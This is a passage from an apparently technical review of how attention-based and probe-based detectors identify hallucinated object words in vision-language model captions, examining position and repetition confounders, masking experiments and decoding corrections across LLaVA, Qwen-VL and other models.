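An overall average can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, hallucinated words receive slightly more image attention than correct words, both early and late in the caption.

| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Share of words that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.18 |
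| Hallucinated | 0.22 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.14 |

The average for correct words is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18, and for hallucinated words it is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.14. Hallucinated words have the lower average, despite having higher attention among both early and late words, only because most of them come late, when attention is lower, and most correct words come early. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If every word had exactly the attention shown for its group, a detector that flags low attention would reach an AUROC of 0.64 over all the words. Within the early words or the late words alone, it would wrongly rank every pair of one correct and one hallucinated word.

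*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model described 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. For each object word, the study took the 20 image patches with the most attention and averaged their weights over all heads in layers 5 to 18. With all positions pooled, correct words had more attention on these patches than hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues found. At most individual positions, however, hallucinated words had as much or more. The 20 patches probably include attention sinks, so this measure differs slightly from SVAR, which adds up the attention on the whole image in the middle layers.

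Repetition is a second confounder. A caption often returns to a real object ("the sink is next to the oven") but usually mentions an invented one only once, so at any given position the correct words include more repeats. Later mentions come with less attention to the image than first mentions, whether or not the object is there, so the repeats lower the average attention for correct words. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated words largely disappeared.

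So repetition partly explained the higher image attention of hallucinated words. Position biases the measured image attention of correct words upward and repetition biases it downward, so a study that corrects for only one can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Attention to the model's own text

Position may also explain why two papers report opposite findings on attention to the text the model has already written. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues sum this attention in their score, PAS, and find more of it for hallucinated words. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, divide it by the number of earlier tokens and find less of it for hallucinated words. In layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention per earlier token was typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones.

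Suppose an early word's attention to the 20 tokens before it totals 0.10, and a late word's attention to the 100 tokens before it totals 0.30. The late word has the higher total but the lower average per token, 0.003 against 0.005. If hallucinated words come later, their position would explain both findings. The two papers used different layers, so position may not be the whole explanation.

A comparison in the PAS paper also supports this explanation. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the model's own text had an AUROC of 0.842. Low attention to the image reached 0.841, low attention to the request 0.839, and low attention to the start-of-sequence token 0.831. The start-of-sequence token contains no information about the photograph or the caption, yet attention to it worked almost as well as the other measures. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute the similarity to the fact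 that attention weights must add up to 1. A lengthening caption is the most obvious reason that the image, the request and the start-of-sequence token would all lose weight at once.

### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well position alone works as a detector. Their baseline counts the tokens before an object's first mention and ignores both the photograph and the content of the caption. They compared it with seven published detectors on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, using only first mentions, which removes the problem of repetition. Averaged over six models, position had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for SVAR and 0.812 for PAS. Dividing the position by the caption's length raised the baseline to 0.805, but this requires the finished caption.

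Their second measure, AUPRC, depends on how common hallucinations are. Calculating it starts with ranking the words from most to least suspicious. The precision at each hallucinated word is the share of words up to and including it that are hallucinated, and AUPRC is roughly the average of these precisions. If two of ten words are hallucinated and they rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the AUPRC is 0.75. The AUROC for the same ranking is 0.875.

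Suppose there are 80 correct words instead of 8, and the second hallucinated word ranks below 20 of them. The AUROC is still 0.875, because the same proportion of pairs is in the right order. But the precision at the second hallucinated word drops to 2/22, and the AUPRC drops to 0.55. This detector is much less useful than the first for someone who has to check every flagged word.

| Model | AUROC, position | AUROC, SVAR | AUROC, PAS | AUPRC, chance | AUPRC, position | AUPRC, SVAR | AUPRC, PAS |
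|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.228 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.514 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.262 | 0.663 | 0.687 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.208 | 0.372 | 0.505 | 0.440 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.183 | 0.370 | 0.481 | 0.398 |
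| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.151 | 0.272 | 0.337 | 0.311 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.214 | 0.455 | 0.504 | 0.487 |

On the two LLaVA models, which most of this research examines, counting tokens (the position baseline) beats SVAR and comes within one AUROC point of PAS. The comparison also slightly favoured the attention scores, because Chen and colleagues used 500 labelled photographs to choose the best layers for models that the original papers had not covered, while the position baseline has nothing to tune.

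Detectors for text-only language models have a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects hallucinations as well as, or better than, more sophisticated methods.

### Changing the text or the image separately

A detector could match the position baseline without depending on position. To check, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth or later sentences of captions, deleted all the sentences before the one with the object, and recalculated the scores. This moves the word closer to the start of the caption, but it also removes the content of the earlier sentences. In a second version, they replaced the earlier sentences with uninformative ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes the same content but leaves the word roughly where it was. The difference between the two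 results is the effect of position.

Deleting the sentences made the words less suspicious by both attention scores. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93 per cent of the change in SVAR and 98 per cent of the change in PAS. The figures were 67 per cent for GLSim and 20 per cent for Contextual Lens, two detectors that compare the word's vector with other vectors in the model. Because the photograph stayed the same throughout, the test could not measure how far SVAR responds to it, so the 93 per cent figure is not the share of SVAR's detection ability that comes from position.

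In another experiment, Chen and colleagues did vary the image, replacing each photograph with a blank grey picture while keeping the caption and its labels. A detector that depends on the photograph should then drop to chance. Internal confidence, which checks the image tokens for the object word, dropped to chance, as did two detectors based on the model's output probabilities. SVAR and PAS kept most of their AUPRC on both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. On these models, attention to featureless grey patches indicated which words were hallucinated almost as well as attention to the real photograph. This is stronger evidence against the scores than their correlation with position, but the result does not hold for every model. Without the photograph, SVAR got worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS got worse on InternVL2.

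How the detectors compare also depends on the kind of error. LLaVA-1.5-13B repeated some errors when it saw only the grey picture. These are the language-based errors, such as an invented microwave that follows from a list of appliances. On them, all five detectors that use internal signals beat the two that use output probabilities, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. The five had no consistent advantage on the remaining errors, such as mistaking a toaster oven for a microwave.

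If the usual order of description creates the position signal, changing the order should weaken it. Chen and colleagues asked the models to start with the smallest or least obvious things in the picture, as a person with impaired vision might want. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. Among objects it mentioned under both prompts, SVAR and PAS were close to chance, and position did no better than the output probabilities. The scores also got worse on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, but less so. Asking for the most obvious objects first, which is close to what models do anyway, left the results almost unchanged.

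### The signal that remains

The case against attention scores is weaker for newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR clearly outperforms position, with an AUROC of 0.793 against 0.739 and an AUPRC of 0.505 against 0.372. The lead grows on Objects365, a second collection of annotated photographs, where Qwen3-VL's hallucinations are less concentrated at the end. Position's AUROC falls to 0.568 there, not far above chance, so position can hardly explain SVAR's 0.715.

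Combining detectors leads to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on position, then added SVAR and PAS. The additions hardly improved it on LLaVA-1.5-13B but improved it substantially on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. However, the advantage over position may not hold from one model version to the next. On Qwen3.5-9B, SVAR's AUROC was 0.787 and position's was 0.783, although SVAR still led in AUPRC, 0.495 to 0.435.

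Averaging over heads probably hides some of the signal too. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore keep the heads separate in HaloProbe, and they use the word's position as an input instead of trying to avoid its influence. The method uses two small neural networks. The first, *f*, receives 4,102 numbers for each object word in LLaVA-1.5. Nearly all of them describe the attention of individual heads, and the rest cover the model's confidence and the word's position and repetition. The training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated words for each combination of position and repetition, so these two features alone can't predict whether a word is hallucinated, and the network has to learn from the internal signals.

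The second network, *g*, receives only position and repetition. It learns from the original, unbalanced data how often a word in that place is correct. Let *s* stand for the internal signals and *c* for position and repetition. Because of the balanced training, the output of *f* gives the ratio

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{correct},\,c)}{P(s\mid\text{hallucinated},\,c)}$$

which is how much more likely these signals are for a correct word than for a hallucinated one in the same place. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, $g/(1-g)$. Converted back into a probability, the result is

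$$P(\text{correct}\mid s,\,c)=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals for "microwave" look doubtful, with *f* = 0.30. Early in the caption, where perhaps 95 per cent of objects are correct, the formula gives 0.285/(0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89. Later, where 70 per cent are correct, it gives 0.21/(0.21 + 0.21), or 0.50. The same signals are therefore more reason for suspicion later in the caption, where errors are more common.

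HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.918 on Shikra and 0.936 on MiniGPT-4. Its accuracy on LLaVA was 90 per cent, only modestly above the roughly 85 per cent that calling every word correct would give. The attention of individual heads contributed a great deal. When Zohrabi and colleagues replaced these attention values with random noise, the AUROC on LLaVA fell to 0.828, while replacing position and repetition with noise lowered the AUROC only to 0.921.

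The method still has trouble with words in unusual places. Its average accuracy was 62.3 per cent on hallucinated words at positions 10 to 30 and correct words at positions 110 to 130, compared with 52.7 per cent for a network with ordinary training and 50 per cent for guessing.

### Choosing among ordinary captions

A detector can reduce hallucination without any change to the model if it picks the best of several captions. In HaloProbe's version of beam search, the model samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens, HaloProbe scores them, and the search continues from the best one. The score is

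$$S=(n_{\text{hal}}+p_{\text{hal}})-\beta\,(n_{\text{corr}}+p_{\text{corr}})$$

where $n_{\text{hal}}$ and $n_{\text{corr}}$ are the numbers of objects that HaloProbe considers hallucinated and correct, and the two *p* terms add its confidence in those judgements, mainly to break ties. The lowest score wins. With β at 0.1, avoiding one hallucinated object counts as much as naming ten correct ones.

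| Model | CHAIR_s, plain beam search | CHAIR_s, with HaloProbe | F1, plain beam search | F1, with HaloProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0 | 25.2 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| Shikra | 44.2 | 19.6 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6 | 10.3 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8 | 15.6 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Hallucinations became much rarer, with CHAIR_s falling by 40 to 67 per cent. F1, which here combines precision and recall for the objects in a caption, hardly changed, so the captions must have left out slightly more of the real objects. The results may also overstate how well the method works, because CHAIR both supplied the labels for training the detector and scored the captions, and all the photographs came from MSCOCO.

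The attention features contributed surprisingly little to the improvement. CHAIR_s on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 25.2 to 26.4 without them, and to 29.2 without position and repetition. The contrast was sharper when Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from finished greedy captions. That lowered CHAIR_s from 51.6 to 17.6 with the full detector, to 20.0 without the attention of individual heads, and to only 37.4 without position and repetition. Much of the benefit evidently comes from knowing where in a caption errors tend to occur.

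Selection does preserve the model's normal way of writing, whereas editing attention weights can disturb it. Zohrabi and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy captions for 500 photographs with and without such an edit. The edit raised the share of redundant two-word sequences from 9.4 to 15.4 per cent and the average length of the longest repeated passage from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. In one bad case, a description of a rice dish ended up repeating "rice pilaf" endlessly. Zhong and colleagues independently found that two methods that increase attention to the image reduced hallucination but made captions more repetitive.

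### What a fair test has to control for

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers compare every new detector with a position baseline and measure how much the detector responds to the image. The baseline should use the same words as the detector and count each object only once. Outscoring the baseline is still not conclusive, because a detector could combine position with the type of object. Spoons and cups, for instance, are small and tend to come late. Researchers therefore need to match correct and hallucinated words in position, repetition and object category before comparing their attention.

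The image test should keep the caption fixed and change only the picture. Hiding only the object is more precise than replacing the whole picture with grey, because the model rarely receives a grey image. A prompt that changes the order of description can then be used to test whether the detector works outside the usual kind of caption.

Two of the detectors that treat attention heads separately have passed at least part of such a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The detector in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* kept most of its performance on words matched in position and category. HaloProbe's first network reached 0.877 on test data with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated words at each position, compared with 0.923 on ordinary data. Both detectors also use the model's confidence, so these results are not due to attention alone.

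## What the attended regions contain, and whether attention tracks correctness

Attention weights show which image patches a model draws on when it generates a word, but not what information it takes from them. A model may attend strongly to a toaster oven and still write "microwave". In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinated objects receive about as much attention as real ones but differ in what the attended patches contain.

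### Similar attention for real and hallucinated objects

Wang and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B with "Describe this image." for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs and recorded the attention weights in all 32 layers. For words that do not name objects, attention to the image was low after the first two layers. For object words, it was high in layers 1 and 2, low in layers 3 to 19, highest in layers 20 to 27, and lower again in the last layers. Averaged over layers 20 to 27, the image attention mass was about the same for real and hallucinated objects.

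The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* extends the comparison to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each with its own range of peak layers. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove the amounts are equal, since a test on a limited sample can miss a small difference.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Jiang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B paid more attention to the image for real objects than for hallucinated ones. The disagreement is probably due mainly to the choice of layers. They measured layers 5 to 18, most of which Wang and colleagues describe as dominated by attention to text. Jiang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the output of each layer's attention calculation. This output favoured the correct object word only slightly in layers 5 to 18 and more strongly in layers 19 to 26. They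 take this to mean that the model collects visual information in the earlier layers and interprets it in the later ones. If so, attention could differ between real and hallucinated words during the first step but be similar during the second.

Averaging over heads also matters. Jiang and colleagues' small network reached an AUROC of 0.873 when trained on the separate heads of layers 19 to 26, nearly the same layers that Wang and colleagues used. The total amount of attention in these layers may be similar, but its distribution across heads clearly differs.

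Neither study controls for a word's position in the caption, so position could explain part of the gap that Jiang and colleagues found. If attention in layers 20 to 27 also falls as the caption grows, the equal averages that Wang and colleagues found imply that hallucinated words get slightly more attention than real words at the same position, as Zohrabi and colleagues found in layers 5 to 18. Hallucination would then be even harder to blame on weak attention, but the attention would no longer be "the same". A fair comparison would have to control for position and exclude repeated mentions.

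A third study of LLaVA-1.5-7B found a signal, as Jiang and colleagues did. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) averages the query-key scores of all image tokens before the softmax function turns them into weights. Across about 3,000 object mentions in 500 captions, this average predicted how often the model hallucinated.

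New text tokens dilute the image attention mass but not the raw average, whose denominator does not grow with the caption. The raw average also weights all 576 patches equally. Raising one patch's score by 5 multiplies that patch's exponential by 148, which could draw much of a head's attention to it, but raises the average score by less than 0.01. The raw average therefore reflects a broad response to the whole image more than attention to one object. A word's position in the caption could still affect the raw average, because the study grouped words only by their scores and a word's query may change as the caption gets longer.

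### Reading the attended patches with the logit lens

Wang and colleagues detect hallucinations by comparing each object word with the content of the patches it attends to. Their check has five steps:

1. Select the nouns whose image attention mass, averaged over layers 20 to 27, is above 0.15.
2. For each noun, find the three image tokens that receive the most attention in those layers.
3. Apply the logit lens to each of the three tokens and take the most probable word.
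4. Compare these words with the noun. Close synonyms count as a match, and so do word pieces, such as "suit" for "suitcase".
5. Flag the noun as hallucinated if none of the three matches.

In one kitchen photograph, a model named a microwave that was not there. The patches it attended to gave the word "vent", which does not match, so the check would flag "microwave".

On 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the check reached an F1 of 0.793 for detecting hallucinated objects, compared with 0.684 for SVAR and 0.681 for internal confidence, which applies the logit lens to every image token. Restricting the search to the attended patches seems to help, so attention may be more useful for choosing which patches to read than as a score. However, the check and internal confidence also differ in which layers they read and how they decide on a match, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

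The result depends on how many patches the check uses. With one patch, it flags too many words, and precision is 0.588, recall 0.851 and F1 0.696. With five patches, a chance match is more likely, and precision is 0.812, recall 0.669 and F1 0.733. Wang and colleagues chose three patches because that setting scored best. The score they compare with SVAR comes from the same test, so some of the lead over SVAR may be due to tuning.

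The check also depends on the logit lens working well. Its F1 was 0.763 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.719 on Shikra and 0.700 on Qwen2-VL, where the logit lens produced meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. The lens can miss a lot, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show in *LatentLens*. Their method stores vectors for words in about three million captions, taken from several layers of the same language model, and finds the ones nearest to an image token's vector. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged that the resulting words fitted the image for 68 per cent of image tokens with this method and 24 per cent with the logit lens.

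Failing to read "sink" from a patch is therefore weak evidence that the vector contains no information about a sink. The average of 24 per cent includes early layers, where the logit lens performs worst, so the problem is probably smaller in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5. The problem is more serious for anyone using the check on a new model.

### Hiding the patches

Even a mismatch between patch and word is only a correlation, since the model might attend to a vent while it writes "microwave" without the vent influencing the word. To test for influence, Wang and colleagues covered the patches that the model attended to most when it named each hallucinated object, then had it caption the photograph again.

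In some cases the hallucinated object disappeared from the new caption. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to visual uncertainty, where the model misread an ambiguous part of the picture. In one example, the model attended to folds of clothing and small shadows when it produced "handbag". In other cases the object remained and the attention moved to different patches. They attribute these errors to a contextual prior, the tendency to name things that usually occur together. The microwave was one example, and another was a chair in a hotel bedroom, for which the attended patches gave the word "lamp". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, errors from visual uncertainty outnumbered those from a contextual prior by about 2 to 1.

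The test can show whether the covered patches affect the caption. Attention scores cannot show this, because high attention and hallucination may occur together when both depend on a third factor, such as position. If the researcher covers a few patches and leaves the model, prompt and decoding method unchanged, any difference in the caption must come from covering those patches. Their confusing content may still not be responsible, because any edit can change the caption in unrelated ways. In one example, covering the patches removed a hallucinated bicycle, but the new caption also left out a parked car that the first had mentioned. Covering the same number of patches elsewhere would show how often words disappear for such incidental reasons, and Wang and colleagues do not report this control.

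The other category has a similar weakness, because a hallucination that survives the mask need not come from language habits. If a toaster oven fills 30 patches and the mask covers three, the rest may still look like a microwave. The ratio of 2 to 1 is therefore best taken as a rough description of how the errors respond to this edit. Chen and colleagues' grey-image test separates the two categories differently, by keeping the caption fixed and removing the whole picture.

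Wang and colleagues use the two categories to choose a correction. For visual uncertainty, they keep the caption written with the masked image. For a contextual prior, they also change the logits:

$$z=(1-\alpha)\,z^{\text{vis}}+\alpha\,z^{\text{mask}}$$

Here $z^{\text{vis}}$ is the vector of logit-lens logits for the most attended patch, and $z^{\text{mask}}$ is the vector of the model's own logits given the masked image. A smaller α gives the patch more influence.

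| Correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 20.4 |
| Masking for all flagged words | 34.2 | 13.9 |
| Changed logits for all flagged words | 40.8 | 16.4 |
| Correction chosen by category | 26.8 | 10.0 |

The combination also had lower CHAIR scores than the eight other decoding and correction methods tested. It did better than either part alone, which fits the idea that hallucinations have two causes. But the second correction acts on words the first left in, so it would probably remove some errors even if all hallucinations had the same cause.

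The best value of α was 0, which discards the model's own logits, so the method writes whatever the logit lens finds in the patch. CHAIR_s rose to 33.1 at α = 0.3, hardly better than masking alone. In the kitchen caption, the method replaced the microwave with "a ventilation system", which is related to what was there. In a photograph of a car park by the water, the corrected caption mentioned "two Hinweis signs", using a German word for "notice". CHAIR does not count either phrase as an error, because neither is on its list of objects.

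### Removing a few image tokens

In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), Che, Liu and colleagues make a similar edit inside the model. They first looked for the layer in which attention best locates objects. For 500 MSCOCO photographs, they measured the share of a word's attention to the image that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. In LLaVA-1.5, this share exceeded 55 per cent in layers 10 to 25 and was highest in layer 15. A large box would receive a high share even if attention were spread evenly, so the comparison between layers is more informative than the percentage.

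For each object word in a caption, their method, EAZY, replaces the five image tokens with the most attention in layer 15 with vectors of zeros. The model then writes the caption again. EAZY treats any object that disappears from the new caption as hallucinated, removes the tokens associated with those objects, and produces a final caption. On average it removes 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, or 1.6 per cent.

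For one photograph of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis, LLaVA-1.5 reported apples and oranges. Removing 14 image tokens made both disappear from its answer, which mentioned the kiwis instead. Removing only three of those tokens, all from a papaya, had the same effect. The logit lens decoded these three as "apple" and "orange".

This case is a problem for Wang and colleagues' check, which detects conflicts between a patch's content and the generated word. The patches here match the hallucinated words, as they would if the model had already misread those patches. Che and colleagues found other cases where the model hallucinated an object while attending to something similar, such as a television while attending to the glass front of a microwave, and a laptop while attending to a black notebook. They also found that the logit lens could not identify all the tokens responsible.

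To measure the effect more widely, Che and colleagues collected 200 photographs on which LLaVA reliably hallucinated, with 333 real and 284 hallucinated objects. Removing the top five tokens for each hallucinated object eliminated 74 per cent of these objects. With eight tokens removed per object, about 80 per cent of hallucinated objects disappeared, compared with about 10 per cent of real ones. Treating an object as hallucinated if it disappeared classified 79 per cent of the objects correctly, compared with 63 per cent for internal confidence.

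These photographs were an unusually favourable test. The improvement was much smaller on 500 randomly chosen MSCOCO photographs, where EAZY reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.6 to 38.8 per cent. EAZY did better with Shikra, reducing the share from 55.8 to 26.6 per cent.

Che and colleagues also tried replacing the top tokens with the average image token, a random one or a neighbouring one. These edits removed 61 to 67 per cent of the hallucinated objects, so most of the effect does not depend on using zeros. But all the edits were to the most attended positions, so there is no comparison with removing five tokens from elsewhere. The resilience of real objects only partly makes up for that missing control. Real objects often cover more patches, and the model may be more certain of them, so they would probably survive many kinds of damage better than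 hallucinated ones.

The real objects that disappeared were mostly small or near the edge of the picture. Objects with long names were also at risk, because EAZY removes five image tokens for each piece of a word. LLaVA splits "microwave" into "mic", "row" and "ave", so EAZY can remove up to 15 image tokens. In one photograph, this erased a real microwave that was only partly visible.

Che and colleagues estimate that visual errors cause 80 per cent of hallucinations and the language prior only 8.6 per cent. When they added heavy noise to the photographs, 20 per cent of the hallucinated objects remained. EAZY could not remove 43 per cent of those, and 43 per cent of 20 is 8.6. They assigned the remaining 11.4 per cent to other causes.

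The calculation probably understates the role of language. Noise changes the whole caption, so a model that no longer recognises a kitchen will not mention a microwave through word association. The calculation counts that microwave as a visual error because the word disappeared with the picture. The 200 photographs are also a selected group, so the estimate is difficult to compare with Wang and colleagues' ratio of 2 to 1.

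### Focused attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether focused attention predicts correct answers to questions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each answer, they averaged the attention over heads and rescaled the weights on the image to add up to 1. They then measured the shape of the attention by its entropy over patches and by the number of separate areas of high attention beyond the first.

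Across 3,090 questions, neither measure had any useful relation to correctness. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas. The 95 per cent confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero, which rules out all but very weak overall correlations.

The rescaling removes the total amount of attention on the image, so this result doesn't test SVAR or any other score based on that total. Pooling the questions may also hide relationships that differ by question type. Mann and colleagues found wrong answers with attention tightly focused on the right object, and correct answers with scattered attention, especially for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is raining. A question about an absent object has no correct region to focus on.

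They then compared several ways of predicting whether an answer to POPE's adversarial questions was correct. The table gives the AUROC of each. A hidden state is the vector that a layer passes on for one token, and a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal values, such as hidden states.

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
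| Model's probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe on attention in all 32 layers | 0.725 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on one hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The attention probe received 18,432 numbers, one for each of the 576 patches in each of the 32 layers. Its AUROC of 0.725 shows that attention contains some information about correctness that simple measures of focus don't capture. The probe probably understates how much, because Mann and colleagues averaged over heads before training it.

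The hidden-state probe has a large lead on two of the models, but it is less dependable than 0.956 suggests. In the same study, another linear probe on LLaVA's final layer reached only 0.620, even though the recommended layer is the last or second to last. On PaliGemma, the hidden-state probe did worse than simple agreement among ten answers. It also scored lower than the model's own answer probability on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs (0.795 against 0.892). A hidden state near the end may also reveal whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no". If one of those answers is wrong more often, a probe can use the answer to predict errors without detecting anything about the image.

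Mann and colleagues also hid the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA and 11.3 on PaliGemma, so the models needed information from those patches. The paper does not report the effect of hiding a random 30 per cent, which would show how much of the loss comes from hiding that much of any picture. The result is still compatible with the near-zero correlations, because a model may need to attend to a dog to answer a question about it and yet answer wrongly when it does.

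### A null result in a diffusion model

The models discussed so far all write from left to right. Diffusion vision-language models start with a blank answer and fill in the words over many steps, in the order the model becomes confident of them. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) looked for an attention signal in one such model, LaViDa-LLaDA. They measured attention to 718 image positions in layers 8, 16 and 24, both averaged over all steps and at the step when the model settled on each word.

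Atabuzzaman and Thomas found no meaningful difference between hallucinated and correct words. The average attention weight per image position was 0.0005 for both, and the entropy was 4.41 and 4.40. A weight of 0.0005 over 718 positions gives an image attention mass of about 0.36. Because of rounding, the true totals could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.39, so the averages could hide a modest difference. Their analysis also covers only three layers of one model and does not examine individual heads. They caution that such broad averages may miss a local signal.

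The step at which the model settled on an object word was more informative. Out of 128 steps, it settled on hallucinated objects 22 to 26 steps later than correct ones on average. Used as a detector, the step had an AUROC of 0.699 on LaViDa-LLaDA and 0.667 on a related model, LaViDa-Dream. A left-to-right model chooses the words at the end of the text last, but these models can fill in a late word anywhere in the caption, so errors may be associated with late decisions as well as late positions.

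### Attending, extracting and deciding

To give a grounded answer, the model must attend to the relevant patches, extract the right information from them and use that information to choose the word. These steps can fail separately. In the fruit-stand photograph, LLaVA attended to a papaya but extracted "apple". In the kitchen photograph, the model attended to a vent and its patches read correctly as "vent", but the model wrote "microwave".

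Mann and colleagues describe models that attended to the right part of an image but then answered incorrectly. When they asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar, its attention was sharply focused on the dog. The logit lens showed the correct answer, "yes", growing stronger over the first ten layers, but "no" had overtaken it by layer 14, and the model answered "no". In another case, LLaVA's attention formed three separate spots on a photograph of three baseball players, yet it counted four and gave that answer a probability of 0.92.

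Much of the decision also takes place outside the attention calculation, where attention weights do not record it. After attention has combined information across tokens, a feed-forward network in each layer processes every token separately. At the layer where Mann and colleagues saw visual information affect the answer most, this network accounted for 82 per cent of the change to the token's vector in LLaVA, 68 per cent in Qwen2-VL and 48 per cent in PaliGemma.

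An attention score can therefore detect a misreading or a bad decision only if the error also affects the attention weights. Similarly, increasing attention to the image could help a model that has neglected the relevant patches, but it might only make a model that mistakes a papaya for an apple more confident in its error.

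## Penalising reliance on summary tokens during beam search

OPERA uses the model's attention weights to choose between candidate words, without changing the weights. It uses the weights between generated words, not those from generated words to the image.

### Columns in the attention matrix

An attention sink in the generated text appears as a bright vertical stripe in the attention matrix, because many later tokens attend to it. Huang and colleagues found such sinks at full stops and quotation marks, and noticed that hallucinated text tended to begin shortly after them. They call these tokens summary tokens. They think the model gathers information from the preceding text in a token with little meaning of its own, and later words then draw on that token instead of the original content. Earlier research on text-only language models had described similar "anchor tokens", which collect information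 in the shallow layers and supply it for predictions in the deep ones.

A single summary token cannot hold all the detail of a photograph and several sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that some visual information is therefore lost, and that the model relies on its language prior instead, for example by adding cars after a sentence about a road.

In support, they report that hallucinations often started within 10 tokens of such a column, and that CHAIR scores rose from one piece to the next when they split captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs at the summary tokens. In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) report an even closer link, with 88.4 per cent of hallucination errors coming within five tokens after a punctuation mark or a simple conjunction such as "and".

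That percentage is hard to interpret, because Shukla and Kira do not say how many correct words fall within the same distance. In "The kitchen has a refrigerator, an oven and a sink", "oven" is the second word after a comma and "sink" is the second word after "and". Captions consist largely of such lists, so most objects are probably named soon after a comma, a full stop or a conjunction, whether or not they are in the picture.

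### Cause or length

The rising CHAIR scores may only reflect position, since the third piece of a caption always comes after the second. A better test would change the separators, or how much there is to describe, without changing the length.

Han, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Skip \n*, inserted a paragraph break into captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and let the model continue. With greedy decoding, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 51.7 to 55.3 per cent when the break followed the first sentence, and to 60.6 per cent when it followed the third. InstructBLIP's share rose from 48.4 per cent to between 58 and 60 per cent, wherever the break came. Han and colleagues think the models learned this from their training data, in which the text after a paragraph break often turns to something new.

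Han and colleagues also prevented the models from producing line breaks, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's share from 51.7 to 38.6 per cent. This made the captions shorter, so they cut the original captions to the same length and scored them again. The share was then 45.0 per cent, so about half of the improvement came from length. With greedy decoding, five of the six models improved at equal length, while InstructBLIP hardly changed. Han and colleagues did not find the problem in GPT-4.

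These experiments show that a separator can cause hallucinations beyond the effect of length. Han and colleagues did not measure attention, so it remains unclear whether concentrated attention is the reason. A paragraph break may instead lead the model to switch from describing the main subject to describing the background, where objects are smaller and harder to recognise.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, gave models less to describe. In one test, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences describing the photograph into the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinations came earlier in the response in both tests. The researchers suggest that the model runs out of objects it recognises and fills the rest of the description with guesses. The cropping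 test is more convincing, because adding sentences to the prompt also lengthens the text before the response.

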